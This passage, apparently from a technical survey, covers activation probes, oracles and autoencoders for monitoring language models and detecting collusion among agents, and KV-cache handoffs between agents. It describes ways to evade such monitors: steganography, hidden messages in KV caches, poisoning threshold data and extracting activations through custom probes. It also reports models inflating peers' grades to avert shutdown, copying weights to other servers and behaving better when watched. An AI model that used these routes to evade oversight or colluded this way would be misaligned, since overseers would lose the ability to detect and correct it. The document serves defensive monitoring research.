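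The chosen probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories to disguise them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text, missed 14% and 21%. On a combined measure that penalizes false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, the probe's error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Kramár and colleagues then let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Flash. This combination had a lower error than either method alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

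### Anthropic's classifier cascade

Anthropic also combines a probe with a model that reads text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the exchange as the model writes, and a running average keeps one odd token from triggering an alarm. The average needs only one stored number between tokens. If it passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier, which reads the text. The system then combines the two results:

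z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

Here z is a score before the sigmoid. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about one-fortieth as much compute as an earlier version that ran a text classifier on every exchange. People paid to attack the system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

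Using a probe can improve detection as well as save money. On recorded jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that combining a probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers, because the probe made different mistakes. When the probe read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and every smaller selection of layers did worse. Least privilege would normally favour giving a monitor one layer, but this result is a reason to give the probe all of them, and the probe still outputs only a single number.

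Google's and Anthropic's probes look for users who misuse a model. In an agent system, the operator also needs to know when the model itself is misbehaving. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports probes that detect an agent exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

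### Monitors that answer in words

An investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for needs something more flexible than a probe. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. An activation oracle is a copy of the monitored model with an adapter. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and the software adds a collected activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

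h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars mean a vector's length, so the formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, took 10 hours on a single high-end GPU.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. In another test, the developers trained models on facts about invented people, then gave the oracle only the activations from a sentence containing a person's name. It answered questions about that person correctly about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Oracles are often wrong, and because they aren't trained to express uncertainty, a wrong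 answer can sound as confident as a right one.

Accuracy scores can also mislead, because an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out. A correct answer then gives no information about the model's internal state beyond what the text itself would provide. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

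A natural-language autoencoder describes a model's activations without being asked a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of the monitored model together. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a written description, and the second, the reconstructor, produces an estimate ĥ of h from the description alone. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The trained autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations, on a scale where always guessing the average activation would score 0%.

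Anthropic used these descriptions when it checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written in English. The descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The researchers had confirmed the cause independently, which was necessary because the descriptions often contain invented details. For example, a description of a text about a royal dynasty might name a king who isn't in the text. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that appears at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

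A description can be false even when the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested verbalizers and reconstructors in an artificial setting with known correct descriptions. The pairs consistently developed private codes, in which the verbalizer wrote false descriptions that the reconstructor used to rebuild the activation. Performance also varies with the kind of text. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained a small autoencoder that recovered 63% of the variation for web pages and chats but only 30% for a model's written reasoning, which is often what an overseer most wants to check.

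Oracles and autoencoders need much broader access than probes. A probe keeps one number from each vector, whereas an oracle needs the whole vector, and often one for every token, because nobody knows in advance what the question will be. An autoencoder can describe a single vector, but users have to compare several tokens to spot invented details. Whoever runs either tool usually also has a copy of the monitored model's weights, and so could recover the input text. Giving investigators only the tool's answers does little to protect that text, since they can ask what the user wrote.

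### When the model changes

A probe's weights w are meaningful only for the model that produced h. Suppose a developer swaps the first two numbers in every final-layer vector and makes the matching swap in the model's output layer. The model's answers stay the same, but a probe that depends on the first number now reads the wrong one. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves more generally that, under standard conditions, two models with identical outputs can have different final-layer vectors, related by h′ = Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c is a fixed vector. Testing a model's answers therefore cannot show whether an old probe still works.

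In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, caused large drops in only 0.8–3.3% of cases. LoRA adapters caused them in 43%, and adapters trained on an already quantized model in 54%. The results were the same whether the server loaded an adapter separately or merged it into the weights. Probes for personal information degraded most, with large drops in 57% of all cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

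The activations usually still contained the information the probes needed, but along a different direction. Realigning the activations, without new labelled examples, fixed all 111 cases in which Duan found that a repair was needed, but someone has to notice the problem first. A component with permission to load an adapter may be able to disable a monitor, by accident or on purpose, even if it has no rights over the monitor itself. One safeguard would be to record which weights and adapters each probe was tested with, and to treat its scores as unreliable when any of them changes.

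Tsatsos's results are more encouraging when measured by AUC. Four probes trained on base models worked almost as well on the chat and reasoning models that developers had made from them. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17–35 degrees, but AUC on the original test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. This is consistent with Duan's study, because these probes did the same job as Duan's most stable ones and both studies used the XSTest prompts. But AUC measures only whether unsafe prompts tend to score higher than safe ones. A monitor needs a fixed threshold, so AUC can stay stable while the monitor's false alarms increase. At the default threshold, the original probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and on the reasoning models they flagged 38–68%.

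Moving a probe between unrelated models takes a different method. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, ran the same few hundred reference examples through every model and described each new input by the angles between its activations and those of the references. Since every model uses the same references, a probe trained on these angles can work on all of them. On average, it kept at least 85% of its advantage over chance, whereas ordinary probes moved between two models of the same size did no better than guessing. But a transferred probe that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem was close to chance on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, even though a probe trained on that model did well. The method also reads every layer, so the operator has to give the monitor broader access.

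Autoencoders can also work on models other than the ones they were trained on. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused them on lightly fine-tuned models without retraining, and quality fell noticeably only for the largest model. Vitenko fitted simple maps that let an autoencoder for a model with 1.7 billion parameters read activations from models with 8 and 30 billion. Someone who obtains a large model's activations may therefore need only a small model to interpret them, although fitting the maps requires activations from both models.

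Even when the weights stay the same, a server can produce slightly different activations for the same request, because its rounding depends on how many requests it processes together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, changed batch sizes and number formats and found that only 0.076% of probe verdicts on prompts changed. The effect was larger once the models began generating text. In a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size alone changed the token at position 20 in a quarter of cases. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, because the probes were reading different text. An investigator who reruns a flagged request may not get the same reply or score, which is a reason to save the originals along with the server's settings.

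### Does reading activations beat reading text?

A probe for harmful requests might detect little more than alarming words. To check this, Tsatsos compared probes with a simple classifier that used only the characters in the prompt. XSTest is a hard test for such a classifier because its safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" On XSTest, the probes scored 0.88–0.93 AUC, while the text classifier scored 0.73. On prompts from another source, the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model.

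A language model is a much stronger baseline. Google's best probes were slightly less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the same prompts. For harmful requests, the main advantages of reading activations are therefore that it costs less and, in Anthropic's tests, that it makes different mistakes from text classifiers. Both advantages could exist even if activations contained nothing that a capable reader could not find in the text. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that simple prompting was good at detecting a model's false statements, which their oracle could also detect.

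Reading activations has a clearer advantage when a model leaves something out of its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions of activations sometimes indicated that a model was treating a conversation as a test when its output did not mention this. The descriptions did so more often for tests than for real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Automated investigators with access to the descriptions were also better at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved badly. However, much of this evidence comes from models built to have a known secret or fault. Even for the secret-keeping models, a text-only method sometimes did as well as or better than the oracle. Supplying a well-chosen opening for the model's reply or the user's next message was often enough to bring out the secret.

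The UK's AI Security Institute writes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Training can also teach a model to defeat a probe, which is one reason to control who may use monitor scores in training. An operator who pays for a strong model to read all the text should probably add probes as a second check, not as a replacement. An operator who cannot afford that gains much more from probes, because most of the traffic would otherwise go unchecked.

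### What activations reveal about private input

Someone with the weights and the last-layer activations can recover the input text exactly, as the first section explained. An oracle can also recover text beyond the tokens whose activations it reads. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs to predict up to 20 tokens before or after those tokens, and to answer questions about a model's confidential instructions using activations from the user's message and the reply. In one test, a model received an encoded instruction that its developers had trained it to follow but never reveal, and the oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time. In the coding assistant, activations from a harmless sentence in the final answer might therefore contain traces of an earlier file or a system prompt.

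Activations can also reveal things the user never wrote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of activations included traits the model had inferred from context, such as a user's gender or occupation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test of whether activations reveal which of nine languages is an essay writer's native language. A person reading the same text might make some of these guesses, but software can make them automatically for every user whose activations it receives.

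Operators should protect saved activations at least as carefully as the prompts that produced them. Deleting a user's messages achieves little if a monitoring database still holds the activations computed from them. Similarly, removing names from the text logs does not remove them from activations already computed.

### Who gets activations and who gets only scores

In both Google's and Anthropic's designs, routine monitoring needs only scores. When a case needs closer attention, the model that reviews it reads the text and still needs no activations. For the coding assistant, the rights could look like this:

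| Component or person | What it receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Routine monitor | probe score, or only an alarm | every request |
| Text classifier | the exchange's text | when the probe raises an alarm |
| Probe developer | raw activations | test prompts without user data |
| Investigator with an oracle or autoencoder | raw activations | one approved case, for a limited time |
| Main model, subagent and tools | nothing | never |

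Probe developers can do much of their work with public or invented prompts, as the studies above did. They can measure how often a probe raises false alarms on real traffic by using its scores and reviewing a sample of the text. An investigator has a stronger case for access to users' raw activations. The oracle could run on the same protected machine as the model, so that the investigator sees its answers and the activations never leave it. This would prevent bulk copying, but someone would still need to review the investigator's questions.

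The operator also has to control who can install probes. Suppose a monitor may see only scores but can choose w and b itself. It could set the first weight to 1, all the others to 0 and b to 0. The score would then be s = sigmoid(h₁), and the monitor could recover the first number in the vector as h₁ = ln(s/(1 − s)). With 5,376 such probes, one for each number, it could copy the entire vector for a token in Gemma 4 31B. Returning only a yes-or-no alarm would slow this down, but the monitor could still narrow down each number by repeatedly changing b. A monitor that can install any probe can therefore, in effect, read raw activations, so one that should receive only scores must use probes that somebody else has approved.

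## Detecting collusion by reading several agents at once

The monitors described so far check one model at a time, but collusion involves at least two. Suppose the coding assistant becomes a small team in which one agent writes the code, another writes the tests and a third reviews both. The first two privately agree to plant a flaw and leave that part of the program untested. The code looks competent and the tests look thorough, so only someone who compares them would notice that the tests skip the flawed function.

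In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this scenario with a fourth agent that decided whether to deploy the program. The honest agents caught the flaw in about two-thirds of runs. When they missed it, the reviewer had relied on the tests and the deployer had relied on the reviewer.

### Why reading the messages may not be enough

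Early work on collusion between language models focused on text. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) studied agents that hide messages inside ordinary-looking text, a technique called steganography. According to the review by Rose and colleagues, later experiments found that badly specified training rewards can lead models to develop simple forms of steganography without being asked to, and that paraphrasing the messages does not always remove the hidden content.

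Combining many messages helps a monitor detect covert signalling when it is given the sender's method of selecting messages, though a real monitor would rarely have this information. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, a 2026 study of covert signalling, a monitor with this information had an AUC of 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 when it combined 16.

Colluders may also reveal very little in public. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees in which some agents secretly tried to swing a vote. In 57% of attempts, none of the colluders argued for their chosen option before the vote. Agents that exchange KV caches instead of text, as in the next section, would give a text monitor even less evidence.

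### How HELIOS combines scores from several agents

HELIOS, the method that Rose and colleagues developed, starts with a linear probe on each agent. They train the probe on activations from agents whose roles they know, so that colluders score higher than honest agents. For agent j, the score is

sⱼ = w·zⱼ

Here zⱼ is the residual-stream vector at the last token of the agent's public message, rescaled so that each component has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. Each model has its own probe, which reads a layer near the middle of the model.

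The monitor then has to turn these scores into one decision about the group, without knowing who might be colluding. Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more. That is 11 groups for four agents and more than a million for 20. HELIOS treats this as a statistical test between "nobody colludes" and "some group G colludes":

Λ = max over G of p_G(s) / p₀(s)

The denominator is the likelihood of the observed scores if nobody colludes, and p_G(s) is their likelihood if group G does. A large Λ means that the scores are much more likely if at least one particular group colludes than if nobody does.

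With some simplifying assumptions, this ratio reduces to short formulas. To find a single agent with an unusual score, the monitor can use the highest score, a method called Peak Suspicion. If two of four agents are known to collude, it can subtract the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, a method called Deception Split. Both derivations assume that the agents' scores are independent, which is unlikely when the agents read each other's messages. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case, because the right choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly each one's score changes.

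### An example with three agents

Deception Split needs to know the number of colluders. Mohsin and Rahman use a formula that does not. For each possible set of suspects C, they compute

S(C) = (average score in C − average score of the others) / √(1/|C| + 1/|others|)

where the vertical bars mean the number of agents in a set. The monitor uses the largest S(C) as its alarm level and names the agents in that set.

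Suppose the code writer scores 2.4, the test writer 2.0 and the reviewer 0.1, measured in standard deviations above an ordinary honest message. For any given number of suspects, the best set consists of the highest scorers, so the monitor has to check only two sets:

- **Code writer alone:** (2.4 − 1.05) / √1.5 = 1.10
- **Code writer and test writer:** (2.2 − 0.1) / √1.5 = 1.71

The second value is larger, so the monitor identifies the pair. Peak Suspicion would give 2.4 and identify only the code writer. Whether 1.71 is high enough to raise an alarm depends on the scores the same formula gives honest teams.

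The formula can miss collusion that involves every agent, because it compares suspects with the rest of the group. If the reviewer joined the scheme and scored 2.2, no honest agent would be left for comparison, and the largest S(C) would fall to 0.24. Peak Suspicion would still be 2.4. An operator should therefore compute both, especially when all the agents are copies of one model and might fail together.

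### How well HELIOS detected collusion

Rose and colleagues tested HELIOS on their own benchmark, NARCBench. They trained the probes on its 50 committee scenarios, in which two of four agents receive secret instructions and a private channel. They then tested the same probes on six other kinds of task, including code review, stock analysis and news writing, and on a blackjack game. In the game, one colluder counts cards and signals the count to a partner through table talk, using a new code each game. In one code, a question meant a low count and an enthusiastic remark meant a high one.

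They used four open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives AUC for one of them, Qwen3-32B. The last column comes from a separate test, described below, in which nobody told the agents to collude.

| Method | What it uses | Six new tasks | Blackjack | Uninstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | highest score | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Deception Split | two highest scores minus the rest | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
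| Asymmetry Probe | average and spread of scores | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Sorted Concatenation | all agents' activations, in order of score | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Activation Alignment | similarity between agents' activations | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The blackjack result is impressive because most text monitors failed to detect collusion in the table talk. But the text still contained enough evidence for Claude Sonnet 5 to identify all 20 collusive games, with no false alarms, after it had seen examples of similar schemes.

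On the six new tasks, a high AUC did not mean that a method could catch most collusive runs with few false alarms. With Llama-3.1-70B, the model that gave the best results overall, the best method caught only 38% of collusive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With two colluders among eight agents, the three methods that use only scores had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.58 on these tasks, although they remained perfect on blackjack.

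A monitor can detect collusion by collecting evidence over many rounds. HELIOS includes a method for this, which Rose and colleagues have not yet tested at scale. Each round produces a number that averages at most 1 when nobody colludes, and the monitor multiplies these numbers. If it raises an alarm only when the product reaches 100, the chance of ever accusing an honest group is at most 1%, however long the conversation lasts.

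### Instructions, decisions and uninstructed collusion

In NARCBench, every colluder has received an instruction to collude and no honest agent has, so a probe could score well just by detecting the instruction. Rose and colleagues showed that a probe trained on two random halves of the honest agents could not tell the halves apart, but this does not rule out the possibility that probes detect the instruction rather than collusion.

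Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction as the colluders but refused. A probe trained like NARCBench's could not distinguish refusers from colluders (AUC 0.46). A new probe, trained with refusers among the honest examples, separated the two perfectly. But when they removed the instruction from the agents' context and ran the same messages through the model again, the new probe's AUC fell to 0.61. The near-perfect blackjack scores may also come from detecting the prompt, since only the colluders' prompts mentioned a card-counting team.

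The activations contain some information about the decision itself. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts that let them choose whether to join, then trained a probe to separate agents that joined from those that refused. Without the instruction, the probe achieved an AUC of 0.73. An improved version caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 86% for the probe that mostly detected the instruction.

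Detecting an instruction is still useful if the operator did not write it, for example when it comes from a web page or a malicious adapter. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into an adapter, so that no prompt mentioned it. Their instruction-detecting probe separated these agents from agents with an honest adapter almost perfectly (AUC 0.995). However, at the alarm threshold from the earlier tests, the probe flagged 21% of groups with the honest adapter, so an operator would have to recalibrate the threshold.

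Collusion that arises without instructions is harder to detect. In the test behind the table's last column, two agents had to approve or reject each other's work, but a software bug kept them from sending enough information to check it. Rose and colleagues counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. The agents admitted to coordinating in only 2 of the 229, and some agents may just have judged badly. All three score-only methods performed at chance. Mohsin and Rahman's probe also performed at chance on episodes from an earlier version of this experiment, where a simple word-based classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly. An operator should therefore keep reading the agents' text even after installing probes.

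### What the monitor needs and what agents must not reach

The score-only methods need one number from each agent for each message and a reliable record of which agent wrote each message. The other two need the full activation vectors, which can reveal private input. None of the methods requires write access to a model. To investigate an alarm, the operator also needs logs. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, a 2026 paper on oversight, recommends recording messages with their times and routes, actions such as tool calls, and every read or write of shared memory.

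The monitor should usually be able to read the agents' prompts as well. Mohsin and Rahman withheld the prompts to test the probes, but they point out that a monitor with the prompts would see an instruction to collude.

Agents should not be able to read the probe's weights, the alarm threshold or anyone's scores. Even knowing that a monitor exists can help them escape it. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was reading their internal state, the share of collusion attempts it caught fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to evade it, the share fell to 55%. Most of the drop came from lower scores overall, so resetting the threshold recovered much of it. Mohsin and Rahman did not test agents that had trained against the probe, which would be a more serious threat.

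Write access needs as much care as read access. An agent that can alter the record of who wrote what could shift suspicion to another agent. If colluders can add their own conversations to the "honest" examples used to set the threshold, they can raise the threshold until their behaviour looks normal. No agent should be able to exempt its own requests from monitoring, as some of the serving plug-ins allow.

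### When the monitor is a copy of the model it watches

A monitor often shares most of its weights with the model it monitors. Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders start as copies of that model, and an operator who wants a capable text monitor may use another copy of it.

*Self-Attribution Bias*, a 2026 study of ten frontier models, found that they often rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated, and much weaker or absent for actions by other models or people. This is a good reason not to let an agent approve its own work in the same conversation. A copy that sees the work in a new conversation, with no sign of who produced it, should be less biased.

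Models may also protect other models. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which models grading their peers inflated low scores to save those peers from shutdown. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting peers. Some models graded accurately only when they believed people were watching. Others copied a peer's weights to another server, which requires access that a monitor should not have. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, lists GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 among the seven models in the study. The scenarios were artificial, and the reports concern peers in general rather than copies of the same model. If the behaviour carries over to real systems, a monitor from another developer might show it too.

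A stronger argument for a differently trained monitor is that copies are likely to make the same mistakes. A web page that deceives the main model will probably deceive its copy, and two copies might settle on the same hidden code without discussing it.

The usual reply is that the alternative may be a weaker model, which will miss more. In the blackjack test, Rose and colleagues gave two text monitors examples from the committee scenarios. Qwen3-32B caught 1 of 20 collusive games and Claude Sonnet 5 caught 11, and neither raised any false alarms. But without examples or a description of the threat, Sonnet flagged every game, honest or not. This is a small comparison on one task, and the two models differ in more than capability.

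An operator with access to a comparably strong model from another developer should probably use it as the monitor. Otherwise, a copy of the monitored model in a separate conversation is better than a monitor that misses nearly everything, provided the copy cannot send messages back to the agents and someone checks a sample of its verdicts. A linear probe is a useful addition because it is a fixed formula and cannot collude with the model, although the model might learn to produce activations that it fails to detect.

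### Agents that belong to different organisations

HELIOS needs access to every agent's activations. A company that runs all its own agents on open models has this access, but a marketplace where many companies' agents meet does not. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the example of suppliers' agents that secretly agree on who will win each contract and at what price. Every bid looks reasonable, and the platform cannot inspect the suppliers' models.

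Ghanem proposes a detector that uses only messages, tool calls and timing. One test shuffles the agents' identities to check whether the real link between who bid what and who won is stronger than chance would explain. The theory predicts that no detector of this kind can do better than guessing if agents exchange hidden information slowly enough. Ghanem has so far published only placeholder results, so the detector's real performance is unknown.

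Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* that legal and privacy rules prevent pooling everyone's logs, even though this would give a fuller picture. They suggest that agents instead exchange signed "trust snapshots", which summarize how reliable each agent's peers have been without revealing private logs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* is a call for research proposals that includes work on detecting collusion from partial observations, ideally with tools that protect privacy.

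The same idea could work for probes. Each organisation would run an agreed probe on its own agent and send only the score to a neutral party, which would compute the group statistic. In the three-agent example, that party would receive 2.4, 2.0 and 0.1 and could name the same pair without seeing any activations. The organisations would have to fix the probe in advance so that nobody could use it to extract activations. They would also have to put scores from different models on a common scale, for instance by comparing each score with that model's scores on honest messages.

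A supplier that profits from rigged bids has a reason to report a low score. A signature proves who sent the score, but not that the probe produced it. Ko and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs and secure hardware that could verify a computation without revealing its private input, but they consider current protocols too slow for real-time use. Checking the probe's arithmetic would take little computation, but proving that the activations came from the model that wrote the bid would take much more.

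Even honest scores may not contain enough information. When agents had to approve each other's work, only the two HELIOS methods that used full activations beat chance, and organisations would want to keep those activations private. One of the two, Activation Alignment, also compares vectors directly, which makes little sense when the agents run on different models. Rose and colleagues got a different result in a smaller test of uninstructed collusion, in which agents could share a solution on a message board. Deception Split, which uses only scores, did best in that test with an AUC of 0.74, but this is weak evidence because only four agents had posted a solution. For now, a platform that hosts other companies' agents will have to rely mainly on what the agents do in public, and score sharing makes most sense between organisations that already have a reason to trust each other.

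## Agents that pass their KV caches to each other

When one agent sends another a text message, the receiving model has to run prefill on every word, even if the sender has already processed the same text. A document that passes through a chain of agents may go through prefill several times. A cache handoff avoids this work by passing on the keys and values the sender has already computed, so the receiver can start writing as if it had read the text itself.

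In the access matrix, a handoff gives the sender more access than a message does. When an agent sends a message, it chooses the words, and the receiver's weights turn them into keys and values. In a handoff, the sender supplies the keys and values directly, so it effectively has write access to part of the receiver's KV cache.

### Handoffs between copies of one model

A handoff is simplest when both agents run the same model, because the receiver can use the cache without any conversion. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a system of this kind called LatentMAS. In one arrangement, four copies of a model act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The first handoff goes like this:

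1. The planner runs prefill on the question and its own instructions, which fills its KV cache.
2. It then reasons without writing any words. A model normally turns its last-layer vector h into a token and takes that token as its next input. Here the software feeds the vector itself back in, after a matrix W has converted it into the form of an input, e = hW. The planner repeats this up to 80 times, and each step adds an entry to the cache.
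3. The software copies the planner's whole cache, with the keys and values of every layer.
4. It places the copy in front of the critic's own cache, layer by layer. The critic's attention then covers the planner's input and wordless steps as well as its own.

The critic and the refiner do the same, and only the solver writes text. The software calculates W once from the model's embedding tables, so the method needs no training.

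The cache grows at every step. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes the memory that agent i passes on as

Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ ⊕ prefillᵢ ⊕ reasoningᵢ

where ⊕ joins two caches end to end. By the last handoff, the solver holds the instructions and input of every agent before it, whether or not it needs them. In a text pipeline, it would receive only what the others wrote.

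On nine benchmarks, LatentMAS scored 14.6% higher on average than a single model when the agents worked in sequence. Most of that gain comes from using several agents, since LatentMAS scored 2.8% higher than agents that exchanged text in the same sequence. When specialists instead reported to a summarizer, it scored 4.6% higher than the text agents. The text agents did better on some tests, such as GSM8K maths problems with Qwen3-4B, where they solved 89.8% and LatentMAS solved 88.2%.

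LatentMAS produced 71–84% fewer output tokens than agents that exchanged text, and ran about four times as fast. A single model was usually faster still. On one set of science questions, Qwen3-14B took 338 seconds by itself, 1,136 seconds in LatentMAS and 5,125 seconds in a team that exchanged text.

### How much a cache can carry

The size of a cache depends on the model's design. For ordinary attention, *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) gives a formula for the quantity of numbers per token, and multiplying by the size of each number gives the size in bytes:

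bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 counts keys and values separately. KV heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each vector. The configuration file for Qwen3-4B on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists 36 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 16-bit numbers, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the same counts of layers and heads. The result is

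2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes

or about 147 kB for each token. The token itself is one choice from a vocabulary of 151,936, which takes log₂(151,936) ≈ 17.2 bits. The cache entry is therefore almost 70,000 times as large as the token it stands for.

A KV cache computed only from text takes up more space than the text but carries no extra information. A dishonest sender can change the numbers in the cache to add a hidden message. Most arbitrary changes would only spoil the receiver's output, so the usable capacity must be much smaller than the cache's raw size. But two colluding agents would need very little capacity, and a monitor that reads only their text messages would miss anything hidden in the cache.

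Even honest agents may communicate through KV caches in ways that are hard to follow. Zou and colleagues estimate that one wordless step in Qwen3-4B can express as much as 236 tokens of text. The estimate is theoretical and rests on an assumption about how models represent concepts.

### Checking a cache by recomputing it

If a cache is supposed to represent a known text, the receiver can run prefill on that text and compare the result with the cache. This is a strong check, but it repeats the computation that the handoff was meant to avoid.

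A partial check takes less computation. The receiver could pick a few positions at random, recompute each one from the earlier entries, and compare the results with the cache it received. But an attacker can change a single position and then correctly recompute everything after it, so only that one entry would fail the check. In a cache of 1,000 tokens, checking 50 random positions would find it one time in 20. The comparison also has to tolerate the small rounding differences described earlier.

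When an agent reasons without words, there is no text to compare its KV cache with. LatentMAS computes its wordless steps without random choices, so someone with the sender's complete input could rerun them. The receiver often lacks that input, since agents tend to divide work because they hold different information. A successful rerun would also prove only that the sender ran the model correctly, and an overseer still wouldn't know what the reasoning was about.

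### Translating a cache for a different model

Different models usually cannot share a cache, because they have different weights and often different numbers of layers. A mapper converts the source model's cache into a form the target model can use. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Heo, Shafipour and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) found that a fairly simple formula works for some pairs of models from the same family.

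To build the mapper, they ran both models on the same 500 web texts of 1,024 tokens each. For every layer of the target, they chose the source layers that predicted it best. They then fitted a matrix W and a constant b for each head, so that a source key k becomes a target key k′:

k′ = rot(unrot(k) · W + b)

Here k joins the keys of the chosen source layers, unrot removes the source's encoding of the token's position, and rot adds the target's. Values carry no position, so they need only their own matrix and constant. Because the conversion is linear, W has an exact solution, which is

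W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

The rows of X are source entries, the rows of Y are the matching target entries, and the small number λ keeps the calculation stable. Fitting took 47 to 87 minutes on a server with eight GPUs.

Heo and colleagues then compared the target's accuracy when it used a mapped cache and when it read the text itself. The table gives the share of its normal accuracy that the target kept with the mapped cache.

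| Source → target | Average of five benchmarks | Same, corrected for guessing | Maths problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B → 32B | 97.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3 8B → 32B | 87.5% | 80.7% | 68.8% |
| Ministral 3 3B → 8B | 76.2% | 65.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 72.8% | 62.9% | 18.2% |
| Ministral 3 3B → 14B | 44.2% | 14.7% | 3.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B → 14B | 41.6% | 11.1% | 1.6% |

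The first column overstates how well the method works, because a model that guesses on multiple-choice questions still gets some right. Losses are much larger on the maths problems, which leave little room for guessing. A 70-billion-parameter Llama that works from the smaller model's cache solves less than a fifth of the problems it could otherwise solve, and the smaller model might well have done better alone.

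The failure in the last row seems fixable. Baser and colleagues traced it to the handling of token positions. With the target's position encoding properly restored, the same kind of mapper let Ministral 3 14B solve 73.6% of the maths problems, compared with 88.0% when the model read the problems itself.

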